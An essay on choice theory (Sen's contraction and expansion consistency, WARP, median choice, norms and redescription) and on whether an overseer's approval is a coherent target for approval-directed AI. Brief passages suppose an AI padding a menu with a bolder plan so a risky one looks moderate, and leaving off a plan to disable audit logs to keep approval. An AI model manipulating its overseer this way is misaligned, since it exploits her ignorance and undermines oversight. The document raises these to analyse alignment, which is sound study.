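# Menu-dependent preferences and whether an overseer's approval is a well-defined target for AI

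## What it means to aim at approval, and how choices can depend on the menu

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people responsible for it want. One proposal is to have the system do whatever its overseer would approve of. The overseer, or principal, is the person (sometimes another model) whose judgement the system has to satisfy. Approval is the overseer's favourable judgement of an action, which can be expressed as a rating, a yes or no, or a choice among several actions.

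The proposal works only if there is an answer to what the overseer would approve of. Yet people's choices often depend on the menu, the set of options in front of them. In *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) give the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies when those are the only desserts, but chooses brownies when chocolate mousse is also available. His preference between pie and brownies seems to depend on the mousse, which he does not eat in either case. If overseers judge actions in the same way, they may approve of one action on a short list and a different one on a longer list, and the AI's designers would have to decide which of the two they meant.

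### Acting on a predicted rating

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. The fullest text of the proposal, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each action "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts these ratings, Hugh need not actually give any. The hypothetical Hugh can therefore spend hours on a decision that a machine makes in a fraction of a second, and he can have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight.

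Christiano wanted such an agent mainly because of the danger of a wrong goal. A system with a slightly mistaken goal has a motive to hide the mistake from its users, whereas a system that follows the ratings of a slightly careless overseer merely behaves carelessly, and somebody notices. The overseer also judges new situations as they arise, so nobody has to decide in advance how the agent should act in them. However, this limits how well the agent can act, because Arthur makes a move only if it looks good to both him and the overseer.

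Christiano also sketched how a programmer might implement this. Suppose that a question-answering system can put probabilities on English sentences. For each action a, Arthur uses it to predict Hugh's answer to the question "on a scale from 0 to 1, how good is the action a?", on the supposition that Hugh understands the current situation and has a few hours to think. Arthur loops over the actions and takes the one with the highest expected answer. In a second version, for a system that learns from examples, Christiano writes the quantity as approval_T(a), where T is the time step, and Arthur chooses

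a* = the action a with the highest E[approval_T(a)],

where E is the expected value given what Arthur knows.

That function takes a time and an action as inputs, but not the other actions open to Arthur. Hugh gives each action a number in turn, and Arthur then compares the numbers. This comparison makes sense only if each action would have received the same number on a different menu. The definition therefore assumes that an AI has a fixed target to aim at, a single ranking of actions that is the same for every menu.

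Christiano's advice to Hugh on how to rate actions fits this badly. He suggests that in simple environments, Hugh can give the best action a 1 and the others a 0. But "best" means best of the available actions, so an action that earns a 1 on a short list may earn a 0 on a longer one. The rating therefore also depends on the menu S, and approval_T(a, S) would be a more accurate notation.

Christiano moves away from the 1-or-0 scheme for a different reason. Arthur comes to a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Under the scheme, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh could either give the high rating only to the choice that was best given the risk, or rate outcomes by their value, with a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a small deduction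 for too much caution. Ratings of outcomes could in principle be independent of the menu, since a collapse is just as bad whatever else Arthur might have done, but it is unclear whether real overseers can produce such ratings.

A defender of the definition could fairly reply that the subscript T includes the menu, because Hugh has to understand the current situation, and that includes what Arthur is able to do. This keeps the maximisation well defined at each step. But the difficulty then lies entirely in what "current situation" means, because Arthur could do vastly more things than Hugh could consider at once, and Christiano does not specify which of them Hugh has in mind when he gives his number.

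### Choice functions and consistency

Choice theory, used by both economists and philosophers, has exact tools for this problem. Let X be a finite set of actions. A menu S is any non-empty subset of X. A choice function C gives the option or options C(S) that the overseer chooses from each menu S. She always chooses at least one option from the menu, so C(S) ≠ ∅ and C(S) ⊆ S. If C(S) has several members, any of them is acceptable to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes the chosen options as those that a deliberating agent has not ruled out. A choice function covers every menu, including the many that nobody will ever present, so it suits a proposal about what a hypothetical Hugh would say.

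Two conditions matter most. Contraction consistency, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen labelled property α, holds when an option that the overseer chooses from a large menu is also one she chooses from any smaller menu that contains it:

if x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(S).

The tallest child in a school is also the tallest in her class, and choices that follow a ranking behave in the same way. Expansion consistency, Sen's property γ, runs in the other direction. If the overseer chooses x from each of several menus, she also chooses x from all of them combined:

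if x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T).

A third condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, which Paul Samuelson introduced into economics in 1938. In the form that Brandt and Harrenstein use, it holds when, for every S ⊆ T,

if C(T) ∩ S ≠ ∅, then C(S) = C(T) ∩ S.

WARP requires that if the small menu still contains some of the options the overseer would choose from the large one, she chooses exactly those. It is stronger than the other two conditions combined.

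Sen proved in 1971, and restated in 1997, that choices over all the menus from a finite set come from one menu-independent comparison of the options exactly when they satisfy both contraction and expansion consistency. To show that the two conditions are sufficient, we define x as at least as good as y when the overseer chooses x from the pair, so that x ∈ C({x, y}). Let S be any menu. If she chooses x from S, then by contraction she also chooses x from {x, y} for every y in S, so x is at least as good as everything on the menu. Conversely, if x is at least as good as everything in S, then she chooses x from each of the pairs {x, y}. Those pairs together make up S, so repeated use of expansion puts x in C(S). Her choices from pairs therefore determine her choices from every other menu.

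Choices made by a single comparison always satisfy both conditions. If an option is at least as good as everything in T, it is at least as good as everything in any part of T, so contraction holds. If an option is at least as good as everything in S and everything in T, it is at least as good as everything in the two combined, so expansion holds.

The comparison that comes out of the theorem is not always a ranking in the everyday sense. It cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences, since the overseer would then have nothing to choose from the options in the cycle, but the ties may fail to line up. Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, has a traveller who takes Amsterdam over Brussels, cannot separate Brussels from Korea or Amsterdam from Korea, and from all three would take either Amsterdam or Korea. One comparison explains all these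 choices. No list from best to worst does, because Korea would have to share a place with Amsterdam and also with Brussels, while Amsterdam stands above Brussels. To get a complete and transitive ranking one needs WARP, as Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959. (A ranking is complete when it compares every two options, and transitive when x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, make x at least as good as z.)

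The complication disappears when an overseer always names exactly one action. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, point out that for such choosers contraction consistency alone is equivalent to WARP. If x is her single choice from T and also belongs to a subset S, contraction makes x her single choice from S, as WARP requires. Contraction also implies expansion. If she picks x from each of two menus and z from the two combined, then z lies in one of those menus, so contraction makes z her choice there, and z must be x.

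This case is the closest to Arthur's, because he must take a single action. Any ranking of finitely many actions can be turned into a score by giving the lowest action 0, the next 1, and so on. So, leaving aside Arthur's uncertainty about Hugh, an approval score that doesn't depend on the menu can reproduce a single-choice overseer's decisions if and only if those decisions are contraction consistent.

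Real people also waver, and may pick differently from the same menu on two occasions. For choice probabilities the matching condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959. Write P(x | S) for the probability that the overseer picks x from S. IIA holds when the odds between two options do not depend on the other options offered:

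P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T) for all menus S and T that contain both.

Under IIA, a new option may draw choices away from x and y only in proportion to their existing shares. Suppose the overseer picks x over y three times in four, and a third option is then added that attracts a fifth of her choices. Under IIA, x must then get 60 per cent and y 20 per cent. Here too, the condition amounts to giving each option a number that doesn't depend on the menu. When no option has zero probability, IIA holds exactly when there is a positive score v for each option such that P(x | S) equals v(x) divided by the sum of the scores of the options on the menu S.

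### An overseer who picks the middle plan

Suppose an AI has drawn up three plans for moving a company's records to a new database. The cautious plan, c, moves one department. The moderate plan, m, moves half the company, and the ambitious plan, a, moves everything at once. The overseer orders plans from most cautious to boldest and picks the middle one. If there is an even number of plans, she picks the more cautious of the middle two.

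| Menu | Her choice | What a single ranking would need |
|---|---|---|
| {c, m} | c | c above m |
| {c, a} | c | c above a |
| {m, a} | m | m above a |
| {c, m, a} | m | m above c and above a |

The top and bottom rows contradict each other, so no ranking or score fits her choices. She breaks the contraction condition by picking m from all three plans but not from {c, m}. She also breaks the expansion condition, because she picks c from {c, m} and from {c, a} but not from the two menus combined.

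The middle-choosing overseer's choices from pairs rank c first, m second and a last, so someone who saw only those choices would not suspect that her choices depend on the menu. Schenone proves that WARP combines two properties, either of which can hold without the other. The first is that choices from pairs form a complete and transitive ranking, and the second is that these pairwise comparisons explain choices from larger menus. In one of his examples, a shopper takes apples over bananas, kiwis and dates, and ranks dates last in pairs, yet would take apples or dates from all four fruits. The shopper's choices, like the overseer's, have the first property but lack the second. An AI that learned the overseer's pairwise ranking perfectly would carry out c when all three plans were available, though she would have picked m.

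Manzini and Mariotti prove that when a person picks exactly one option from each menu, every violation of WARP involves at least one of two patterns. In one, the person's choices from pairs form a cycle. In the other, some option, such as plan c, beats every other option on a menu in pairwise choices but is not chosen from the full menu.

The same paper shows that the middle-choosing overseer cannot be eliminating plans through a fixed sequence of criteria that compare them two at a time. Many people choose by elimination, as when an investor drops the portfolios that are too risky and then takes the highest expected return among the rest. Such a procedure can produce cycles, but it can never reject an option that wins all its pairs, however many criteria it uses. For each rival plan, the first criterion that separates it from c must favour c, because c wins that pair, so every rival is eventually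 eliminated and c survives.

Xu's *Norm-Constrained Choices* (2007) analyses the middle-choosing overseer's rule and connects choosing the median with Confucius' teaching that one should strike a balance. In Xu's model, a norm first rules out some of the options on the menu, and the person then takes the best of the rest by a single fixed order. The overseer's order ranks bolder plans higher. Her norm rules out the bolder half of the menu, rounded down when the number of plans is odd, and she takes the boldest plan left. From {c, m, a}, the norm removes a and she takes m. From {c, m}, it removes m and she takes c. Her order of plans stays the same, but which plans count as too bold depends on the menu.

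So she violates expansion consistency because she follows a policy. Xu derives the median rule from five axioms, and one of them, anti-unanimity, directly opposes expansion consistency. It requires that if x is chosen over y and over z in pairwise choices, x must not be chosen from all three.

Her choices would still depend on the menu without the tie-break, which makes her lean towards caution only when the number of options is even. Gaertner and Xu (1999), in *On rationalizability of choice functions*, studied median choice with no tie-break, so that both middle options count as chosen from an even-numbered menu. They found that this rule also violates most of the standard conditions for contraction and expansion. For example, if a reckless plan r is added, an overseer who follows this rule would accept either m or a from {c, m, a, r}. If c is then withdrawn, only a is in the middle, so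 she no longer accepts m, even though she was not going to choose c.

The rule also makes the overseer easy to steer. She picks m from {c, m, a}. Adding two plans bolder than a puts a in the middle of the list, so she now approves a, the plan that moves everything at once, even though she picks neither of the added plans.

### Framing, cycles and changes of mind

Menu dependence is easy to confuse with other ways a person's choices can shift, which need different remedies. One of these is framing, where two wordings of the same decision lead to different choices. An overseer might accept m when told that it succeeds nine times in ten, but choose c when told that m fails one time in ten. The menu is {c, m} both times, so C({c, m}) has no single value, and she has no choice function unless the wording is added as an input. The middle-choosing overseer does have a choice function, because she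 gives the same answer however the plans are worded or ordered, but no ranking generates her answers. An overseer also has no obvious reason to treat two wordings of one decision differently, whereas an extra plan changes what she can have, and perhaps what she knows.

Pairwise choices are enough to reveal a cyclic preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will keep paying a dealer 10 cents for each swap indefinitely. Cycles are common in laboratory experiments. Manzini and Mariotti cite a 1991 experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden in which 64 per cent of subjects had at least one cycle among just three options. If an overseer's preferences form a cycle, an AI has no top action to aim at. The middle-choosing overseer's pairwise choices do give a top action, c, but it is the wrong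 one for the larger menu.

If a dealer offers her one swap at a time, she will trade until she holds c and then stop. He can still make money by varying the menu. If she holds c and he offers m or a in exchange, she is choosing among three plans and will pay a little for m. If he then offers only c, she is choosing between two plans and will pay to go back to c. This works only if she treats each offer as a new menu and forgets the last one, which is a strong assumption.

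An overseer can change her mind over time even if the menu stays the same. People's preferences drift with habit, belief and bodily state; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the correlation between blood sugar and feeding behaviour. An overseer who picks c from {c, m} on Monday and m from the same pair on Friday has changed her mind, and an AI can handle this by attaching a date to her approval, as Christiano's subscript T already does. To distinguish a change of mind from menu dependence, one can ask her about the pair, then about all three plans, then about the pair again. If seeing three plans changed her mind, she still picks m on the last question, while an overseer who chooses the middle of three plans goes back to c. The test is not perfect, because an overseer may learn something about the other two plans from the third and still know it after the third is removed.

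### Five views of the middle-choosing overseer

There are several views about what she would approve of when the AI has c, m and a available. On one view, her approval rightly changes with the menu, because the other available options can affect whether an action is right, as when a polite guest takes an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one. Another view includes the menu in the description of each option, so that taking m as the middle of three plans and taking m as the bolder of two are different actions, each with a fixed place in a single ranking. Others regard menu effects as errors and hold that she has a stable underlying preference between c and m, which a careful designer could recover from her inconsistent choices. A more guarded view counts only approval that survives every change of menu, which lets the AI rule out a whenever c or m is available but does not settle the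 choice between c and m. Finally, if people construct their approval when asked, as a good deal of psychology suggests, the AI had no fact to predict about c and m until someone asked her about a particular menu.

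## The view that approval rightly changes with the menu

On this view, the overseer who picks c from two plans and m from three has made no mistake. Both choices express what she approves of, and an AI should go by her choice for the menu it faces. The view rests on Sen's argument in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

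Part of the argument is that choices are unlike statements. Gekker explains in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice* (2002) that a statement and its denial contradict each other whatever anyone wants, but whether choosing x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} is contradictory depends on what the chooser wants. The two choices conflict if she always wants the largest slice of cake. But if she wants the second largest, and z is larger than y and y larger than x, both choices are right.

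Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, illustrates this by giving each of Sen's choosers a twin who has the same beliefs and makes the same choices, but lacks the concern that explains the original's choices. The overseer who picks the middle option could have such a twin, who gives the same answers but cares only about finishing the migration quickly. Plan a is the quickest, so the twin made a mistake each time she passed it over, whereas the overseer was following her policy. An AI that had only the record of choices could not tell which of the two it was working for.

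### Reasons for a choice to depend on the menu

In Sen's best-known case, a dinner guest takes nothing if there is only one apple in the basket, but takes one if there are two. If x is taking nothing, y is taking one apple and z is taking the other, then C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}, which breaks contraction consistency. She likes apples equally well in both cases but does not want to take the last one. An overseer could be in the same position if several departments share the weekends on which the company can take its systems offline. She approves a plan that uses one weekend when two are free, but tells the AI to wait when only one is. She would not use the second weekend, but it matters to her because it leaves something for the other departments.

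A chooser can also learn something from the menu. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Similarly, an overseer might prefer letting the AI carry out plan m to having her staff do the work by hand. But if the AI's list also includes a version of m with the audit logs switched off, she may well reject both versions and give the work to her staff.

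Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish these two examples. The guest's concern cannot be stated without mentioning the menu, since "the last apple" means the last one in the basket. The person invited to tea wants to avoid the company of drug users, which she could say without mentioning any menu. What her acquaintance offers affects only her information, so her ranking of outcomes can stay fixed. She likes tea in a cocaine-free home best, then staying at home, then tea in a home where people take cocaine.

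The same is true of the overseer who finds the plan to switch off the logs. Suppose she values plan m at 1 if the AI is honest and −9 if it is not, and doing the work by hand at 0. She should approve m if she is more than 90 per cent sure that the AI is honest. Seeing the extra plan on the list lowers her confidence without changing any of the three values.

The range of options on a menu may also be evidence of what is realistic. A voter who wants moderate reform but doesn't know how much a government could manage may judge this from the range of the candidates' programmes. If a more radical candidate joins the race, a programme that looked extreme now looks moderate, and she can reasonably switch to it. Similarly, if the middle-choosing overseer doesn't know how many records the company can safely move at once, she may take the boldest plan on the list as a sign of what the engineers consider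 feasible. But this is a good reason to approve m only if plan a is on the list because somebody thought it feasible. If the AI added plan a to get m approved by making m look moderate, the range is not evidence of what is feasible.

The range can matter even to an overseer who knows everything about the plans. In a 1957 example from Luce and Howard Raiffa, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss, an arbitrator divides gains between two people and considers how far each falls short of the most they could have had. Suppose an overseer judges plans for two departments, engineering and sales, in this way and picks the plan whose larger shortfall is smallest. The figures are hours saved per week.

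| Plan | Engineering | Sales | Larger shortfall, all four plans | Larger shortfall, plan 1 withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

She picks plan 2 when all four plans are available. If plan 1 is removed, the most engineering could get falls from 10 hours to 5. Plan 2 would then require no sacrifice from engineering and leave sales to bear all of it, so she switches to plan 3. Plan 1 was never a serious candidate, but it affected her choice because she measured engineering's sacrifice against it.

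People may also change their choice in protest when someone removes an option. Baccelli recounts an example from Sen's 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, in which a reader chooses the government's newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale, but reads nothing if the dissident paper is removed, because he doesn't want anyone to choose for him. An overseer might likewise accept plan m from an AI vendor when the list includes exporting the records to a rival's database, but cancel the migration if the vendor removes that option.

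*Reactance* (Ghersengorin and Boissonnet 2022) gives an exact model of such reactions. Its main example is a ban on phosphate detergents in the Miami area, after which some people who had not used phosphates before began to buy them in neighbouring counties at extra cost. In the model, a person sorts the detergents into two types, phosphate and phosphate-free, and finds the available option of each type with the highest ordinary welfare. She then compares these two options by a second score, which adds a bonus to options that would restore a lost freedom. Suppose the phosphate-free detergent has a welfare of 3, phosphate detergent bought in Miami has 2, and phosphate detergent from the next county has 1 plus a bonus of 3. Before the ban, the best phosphate option is the Miami one, and she chooses phosphate-free because 3 is more than 2. After the ban, the best phosphate option is the one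 from the next county, and she chooses it because its score of 4 is more than 3.

The model also implies that shortening a list to prevent a bad choice can provoke a worse one. Ghersengorin and Boissonnet apply it to a manager who limits what a biased but better-informed subordinate may do. To keep the subordinate from choosing a worse action in defiance, the manager must either remove still more options or allow the ones the subordinate wanted in the first place.

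### Rankings indexed by menu

Formally, Sen proposes attaching the menu to the ranking. The notation x R^S y means that the overseer, faced with menu S, regards x as at least as good as y. She chooses the options on S that are, by R^S, at least as good as all the others. The middle-choosing overseer's ranking on {c, m} puts c above m, and her ranking on {c, m, a} puts m above c. Her preference would be menu-independent if there were one relation R over all actions and each R^S were R applied to the options on S.

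Theorem 3.1 of Sen's 1997 paper states that a menu-independent preference always produces menu-independent choices, but menu-independent choices can also come from a menu-dependent preference. This is possible because a choice shows only which option ranked highest. Suppose an overseer picks plan c whenever it is available and picks m from {m, a}. The single ranking c, m, a produces all of these choices. Yet with all three plans available, she might consider a better than m, perhaps because she sees no point in giving up the safety of c for half a migration. Her choices would never show this, since she picks c anyway. An AI that watched her choose would infer that she ranks m above a, but it would find the reverse if it asked her to rate all three plans.

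In the same paper, Sen considers a person who first narrows the menu S to a permissible part, K(S), and then chooses the best option in it by a fixed ranking R. Xu's median rule has this structure, where K(S) is the set of plans that the norm leaves. Theorem 6.1 shows that such a person behaves exactly as if she had a menu-dependent preference. That preference ranks every permissible option above every impermissible one and ranks the permissible options among themselves by R, so its top option is the one R would select from K(S). For the middle-choosing overseer, this gives the ranking m, c, a on the full menu and c, m on the pair.

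We therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she thinks a is a bad plan or an excellent one that would be wrong to choose from this list. The difference doesn't matter for an AI that only has to pick from the same menus again, but it does matter if the norm stops applying, for example because the board tells her to be as bold as she likes.

### The norm and ranking behind the choices

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, use a similar idea to reconcile Sen's examples with the traditional theory. They represent a norm N as a list of pairs (S, w), each of which forbids the choice of w from S. Let A_N(S) be the options on S that the norm permits, of which there must be at least one. Choices are rational given the norm if there is a relation R such that, for every menu S,

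x ∈ C(S) exactly when x ∈ A_N(S) and x R y for all y ∈ A_N(S).

So a chosen option has to be at least as good as the other permitted options, but the choice implies nothing about how it compares with the forbidden ones. The dinner guest's norm consists of the single pair ({x, y}, y), which forbids taking the last apple. When she leaves that apple, she reveals nothing about her taste for apples, since she was not free to take it. When she takes one of two, she reveals that she likes an apple at least as much as nothing, which no longer conflicts with her leaving the last one.

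Bossert and Suzumura also prove when R can be a complete and transitive ranking. An option x is revealed at least as good as y if the person chooses x from some menu on which the norm permits y. If x is revealed at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is also revealed at least as good as z. The condition is that, from each menu, the person chooses every permitted option that is revealed at least as good as all the permitted options on it. If the norm forbids nothing, this is the traditional condition for choices to follow a ranking.

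If Sen is right, what the overseer would approve of is a definite function from menus to actions, and an AI that has both the function and the menu can work out what to do. It still has no ranking of actions to aim at. The norm and ranking behind her choices stay the same from menu to menu, so they could be proposed as the real target, but different norms and rankings can produce the same choices. Below, two people give the same answers as the middle-choosing overseer. One favours boldness but follows Xu's norm, and the other favours caution but thinks it timid to take the most cautious of three or more plans.

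| | Bold, restrained by a norm | Cautious, pushed on by a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, best first | a, m, c | c, m, a |
| Choice from {c, m} | c | c |
| Choice from {c, a} | c | c |
| Choice from {m, a} | m | m |
| Choice from {c, m, a} | m | m |
| Choice if two plans bolder than a are added | a | m |
| Choice from {c, m, a} if the norm is lifted | a | c |

The two overseers make all the same choices from c, m and a, but their underlying rankings are opposites. An AI that tried to satisfy the ranking without the norm would move every department at once for one overseer and a single department for the other. Longer menus can help tell the two apart, and so can asking the overseer for her reasons. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, characterises the choice functions that only one norm fits. The middle-choosing overseer's choices from three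 plans are not among them.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also object to Bossert and Suzumura's account because people do not always obey their norms. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party, even though he would leave the last pear. The overseer who leaves the last free weekend for other departments might take it if the payroll would otherwise fail. The arbitrator who looks at shortfalls weighs them along with whatever else matters, and does not treat any division of the gains as forbidden. This seems right to me as a description of most norms, and it favours Sen's menu-indexed preference, which can give a norm some weight without making it absolute.

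### Whether the view licenses anything

An obvious worry is that enough freedom to invent norms lets one excuse any behaviour, and formally it does. Any choice function, however erratic, satisfies Bossert and Suzumura's definition if the norm forbids every option that the person does not choose and R treats all options as ties. They place no restrictions on where a norm comes from, though they add that they do not regard every norm as desirable.

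In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' framework, the excuse depends on which differences between menus matter to the chooser, and these are specified in advance. If none matter, the framework reduces to the ordinary theory, and the dinner guest is inconsistent. If every difference matters, no choices can count as inconsistent. The useful cases lie in between. For example, a guest who cares only about whether an apple is the last of its kind is inconsistent if she takes one from a basket of two but, with nothing else changed, refuses one from a basket of twenty, since neither apple is the last.

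A defender of Sen's view can therefore ask for the overseer's reason first and then check whether her choices fit it. Different reasons imply different patterns of choice, so a stated reason can turn out to be wrong. For instance, in Ghersengorin and Boissonnet's model of reactions to a restricted menu, choices must satisfy expansion consistency, and the middle-choosing overseer's do not. So resentment at losing a, at least as they model it, doesn't explain her switch from m to c when a disappears.

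An observer still cannot be certain that a person has chosen inconsistently, because he could always have missed one of her concerns. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that an apparent inconsistency shows only that the observer has misunderstood what the person cares about, or that she chooses inconsistently, or both. They take this to support Sen against Bossert and Suzumura's hope for a "peaceful co-existence" with the traditional theory, because nobody can write down the right norm without already knowing the person's concerns. The designers of an AI therefore need the overseer's reasons as well as her choices, and any verdict that she has erred is provisional.

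### Whether the examples break the axiom at all

Baccelli accepts that consistency depends on what the chooser wants, but doubts that Sen's examples are real violations of contraction consistency. The tea example works only if the small menu comes first. Someone who has already heard the offer of cocaine will stay at home even if the acquaintance then offers only tea. A choice function covers a set of menus in no particular order, so Baccelli argues that it should describe a person who has already learned whatever she can from the menus. She stays at home in both cases, so her choices don't violate contraction consistency.

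Gekker reports that the economist Kaushik Basu, replying to Sen, draws a more damaging conclusion from the same observation. If the person offered tea accepts it the first time and refuses it after seeing the cocaine, she has made two different choices from the same menu, so she has no choice function.

These objections succeed against the tea example. They also show that the information a menu provides is a poor reason for the approval of Christiano's idealised Hugh to depend on it, since Hugh has hours to think and the benefit of hindsight. He should know if the AI would have considered switching off the audit logs, even if that plan isn't on his list. An AI that left the plan off to keep his approval would be exploiting his ignorance.

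The other examples are harder to dismiss. Baccelli suggests that the reader who boycotts the government's newspaper is really choosing among menus, and would consistently pick the newsstand with more papers if he could. That may be so, but he can't choose the newsstand, and he still has to decide what to read. Likewise, an overseer whose vendor has removed the export option still has to tell the AI whether to go ahead with m.

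Baccelli describes the slices of cake by their rank in size, so the person who takes the second-largest slice picks "the second largest" every time and satisfies contraction consistency. Sen rejected such redescriptions as a way of restoring consistency between menus. Even if they succeed, they give the AI a fixed preference for a position on the menu, and the AI still has to know the menu to tell which plan occupies that position.

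The menu alone may not determine the dinner guest's choice. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, imagines a guest called Mike who leaves the last apple in the bowl but accepts it if the host hands it to him. When a drunken guest hands it to him instead, shouting "to hell with good manners", he declines. In all three situations, his options are one apple or nothing. Similarly, the overseer who leaves the last free weekend to other departments might take it if they had told her they didn't need it. Her approval would then depend on both the menu and the circumstances her norm refers to, so an AI that knew only which plans were available would not know which one she would approve.

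## The view that the menu belongs in the description of the option

Jullien's guest Mike contradicts himself only if he had the same two options each time, and a natural reply is that he did not. Taking the last apple from a bowl, accepting it from the host and accepting it from a drunk are three different actions, and he may feel differently about each. Similarly, the dinner guest who leaves the last apple but takes one of two can say that these are different actions, so she has not reversed a preference. Choice theorists often give this reply in a single sentence. Brandt and Harrenstein, for example, remark in a footnote that one can usually avoid Sen's kind of context-dependence by redefining the alternatives.

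If the reply works, the overseer who picks c from two plans and m from three has a stable ranking after all. She ranks plans together with certain facts about the lists they appear on, and an AI could aim at that ranking.

### One ranking for all the choices

Neumann (2007) argues in *Choosing and Describing* that Sen's choosers look inconsistent only because the descriptions of their options leave out something crucial to the choice. An adequate description includes every feature that a person needs to apply her own rule. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake has to know how each slice ranks by size, so the rank belongs in the description. Neumann adds that these features must be non-normative. "The last apple" qualifies, since anyone can check it by counting, but "the impolite apple" does not. This keeps the guest's rule against taking the last apple in her ranking of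 the options rather than in their descriptions.

In Sen's version, taking an apple had to rank both below taking nothing and above it. Suppose we split "an apple" into "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves another in the basket". When the basket holds one apple, the diner can take the last apple or nothing, and she takes nothing. When it holds two, she can take an apple that leaves another or nothing, and she takes the apple. Both choices fit a single ranking, with an apple that leaves another first, nothing second and the last apple third.

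The same method works for the middle-choosing overseer. The relevant feature, taken from Xu's norm, is whether a plan lies in the bolder half of the list (rounded down). A plus sign marks the plans that do.

| Menu | The plans as redescribed | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| {c, m} | c, m⁺ | c |
| {c, a} | c, a⁺ | c |
| {m, a} | m, a⁺ | m |
| {c, m, a} | c, m, a⁺ | m |

The ranking *m*, *c*, *m*⁺, *a*⁺ fits every row. On longer lists, option *a* may fall outside the bolder half, so the ranking also needs *a* without the plus sign, which goes at the top.

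Sen's tea example needs a different redescription, because the menu matters there only for what the chooser learns from it. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss a 2001 model by Walter Bossert in which accepting tea stands for a set of two possible outcomes, tea in a home with cocaine and tea in a home without it. Once the acquaintance offers cocaine, only the first outcome remains in the set, and a single ranking of such sets explains both choices. Likewise, when an overseer finds a plan to switch off the audit logs, the description of m would have to include what she knows about the AI.

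### When every option carries its menu

Sen objects that redescribing the options can make any choices count as consistent. Suppose we include the whole menu in each option's description, so that x on menu S becomes the pair (x, S). Two different menus then have no options in common. Contraction and expansion consistency both compare choices of the same option from different menus, so neither condition rules anything out. We can also trivially construct a ranking that fits the choices by putting all the chosen pairs in a top tier and the rest in a bottom one.

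The three migration plans, c, m and a, form four menus with more than one plan. An overseer who always names one plan can answer these menus in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only 6 of these patterns fit a ranking of the three plans. If the description of each plan includes the whole menu, all 24 fit, so the claim that she has a stable ranking does not rule out any pattern of choices.

The philosopher John Broome raised a similar problem for cyclic preferences in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) recounts his example. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. If "home" is split into a cowardly and a non-cowardly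 version, the cycle becomes a ranking, with the non-cowardly version at the top and the cowardly one at the bottom.

That seems a fair account of Maurice, but redescribing the options in the same way also makes the preferences of people who are simply confused transitive. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of investing in Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

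A defender of redescription can answer that an option's description needn't include the whole menu. The descriptions of the overseer's options included only one fact about the list, so the theory still rules out some patterns of choice. If plans differ only in what they do and whether they lie in the bolder half of the list, only 10 of the 24 patterns fit a strict ranking. An overseer who rejected a in both pairs and then chose it from all three plans would still be inconsistent, because a lies in the bolder half each time.

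Baccelli and Mongin object that redescriptions typically make the consistency conditions hold vacuously. They think a good redescription would make the conditions require the puzzling choice. The overseer's case meets this standard only in part. Given that she picks m from all three plans, contraction now requires her to pick m from {m, a}, as she does. But it implies nothing about her puzzling choice of c over m⁺, because m⁺ is not on the longer menu.

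Their complaint does not hold for every redescription, however. They count the cake example with the slices described by rank, which they credit to Neumann, among the vacuous cases. But "largest" and "second largest" are on both the three-slice and two-slice menus, so choosing the second largest of three requires choosing the second largest of two. The condition still restricts choice here because the description is so coarse. For an overseer, the same coarseness would be dangerous. An AI that described plans only by their position would have to treat the middle of three reckless plans exactly like the middle of three sensible ones.

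### Which differences count

Whether redescription answers Sen depends on who decides which features to include. Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice may treat the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes if cowardice really makes one of them worse, but Herb cannot treat the two purchases of Fiat as different if the alternative doesn't affect how good the investment is.

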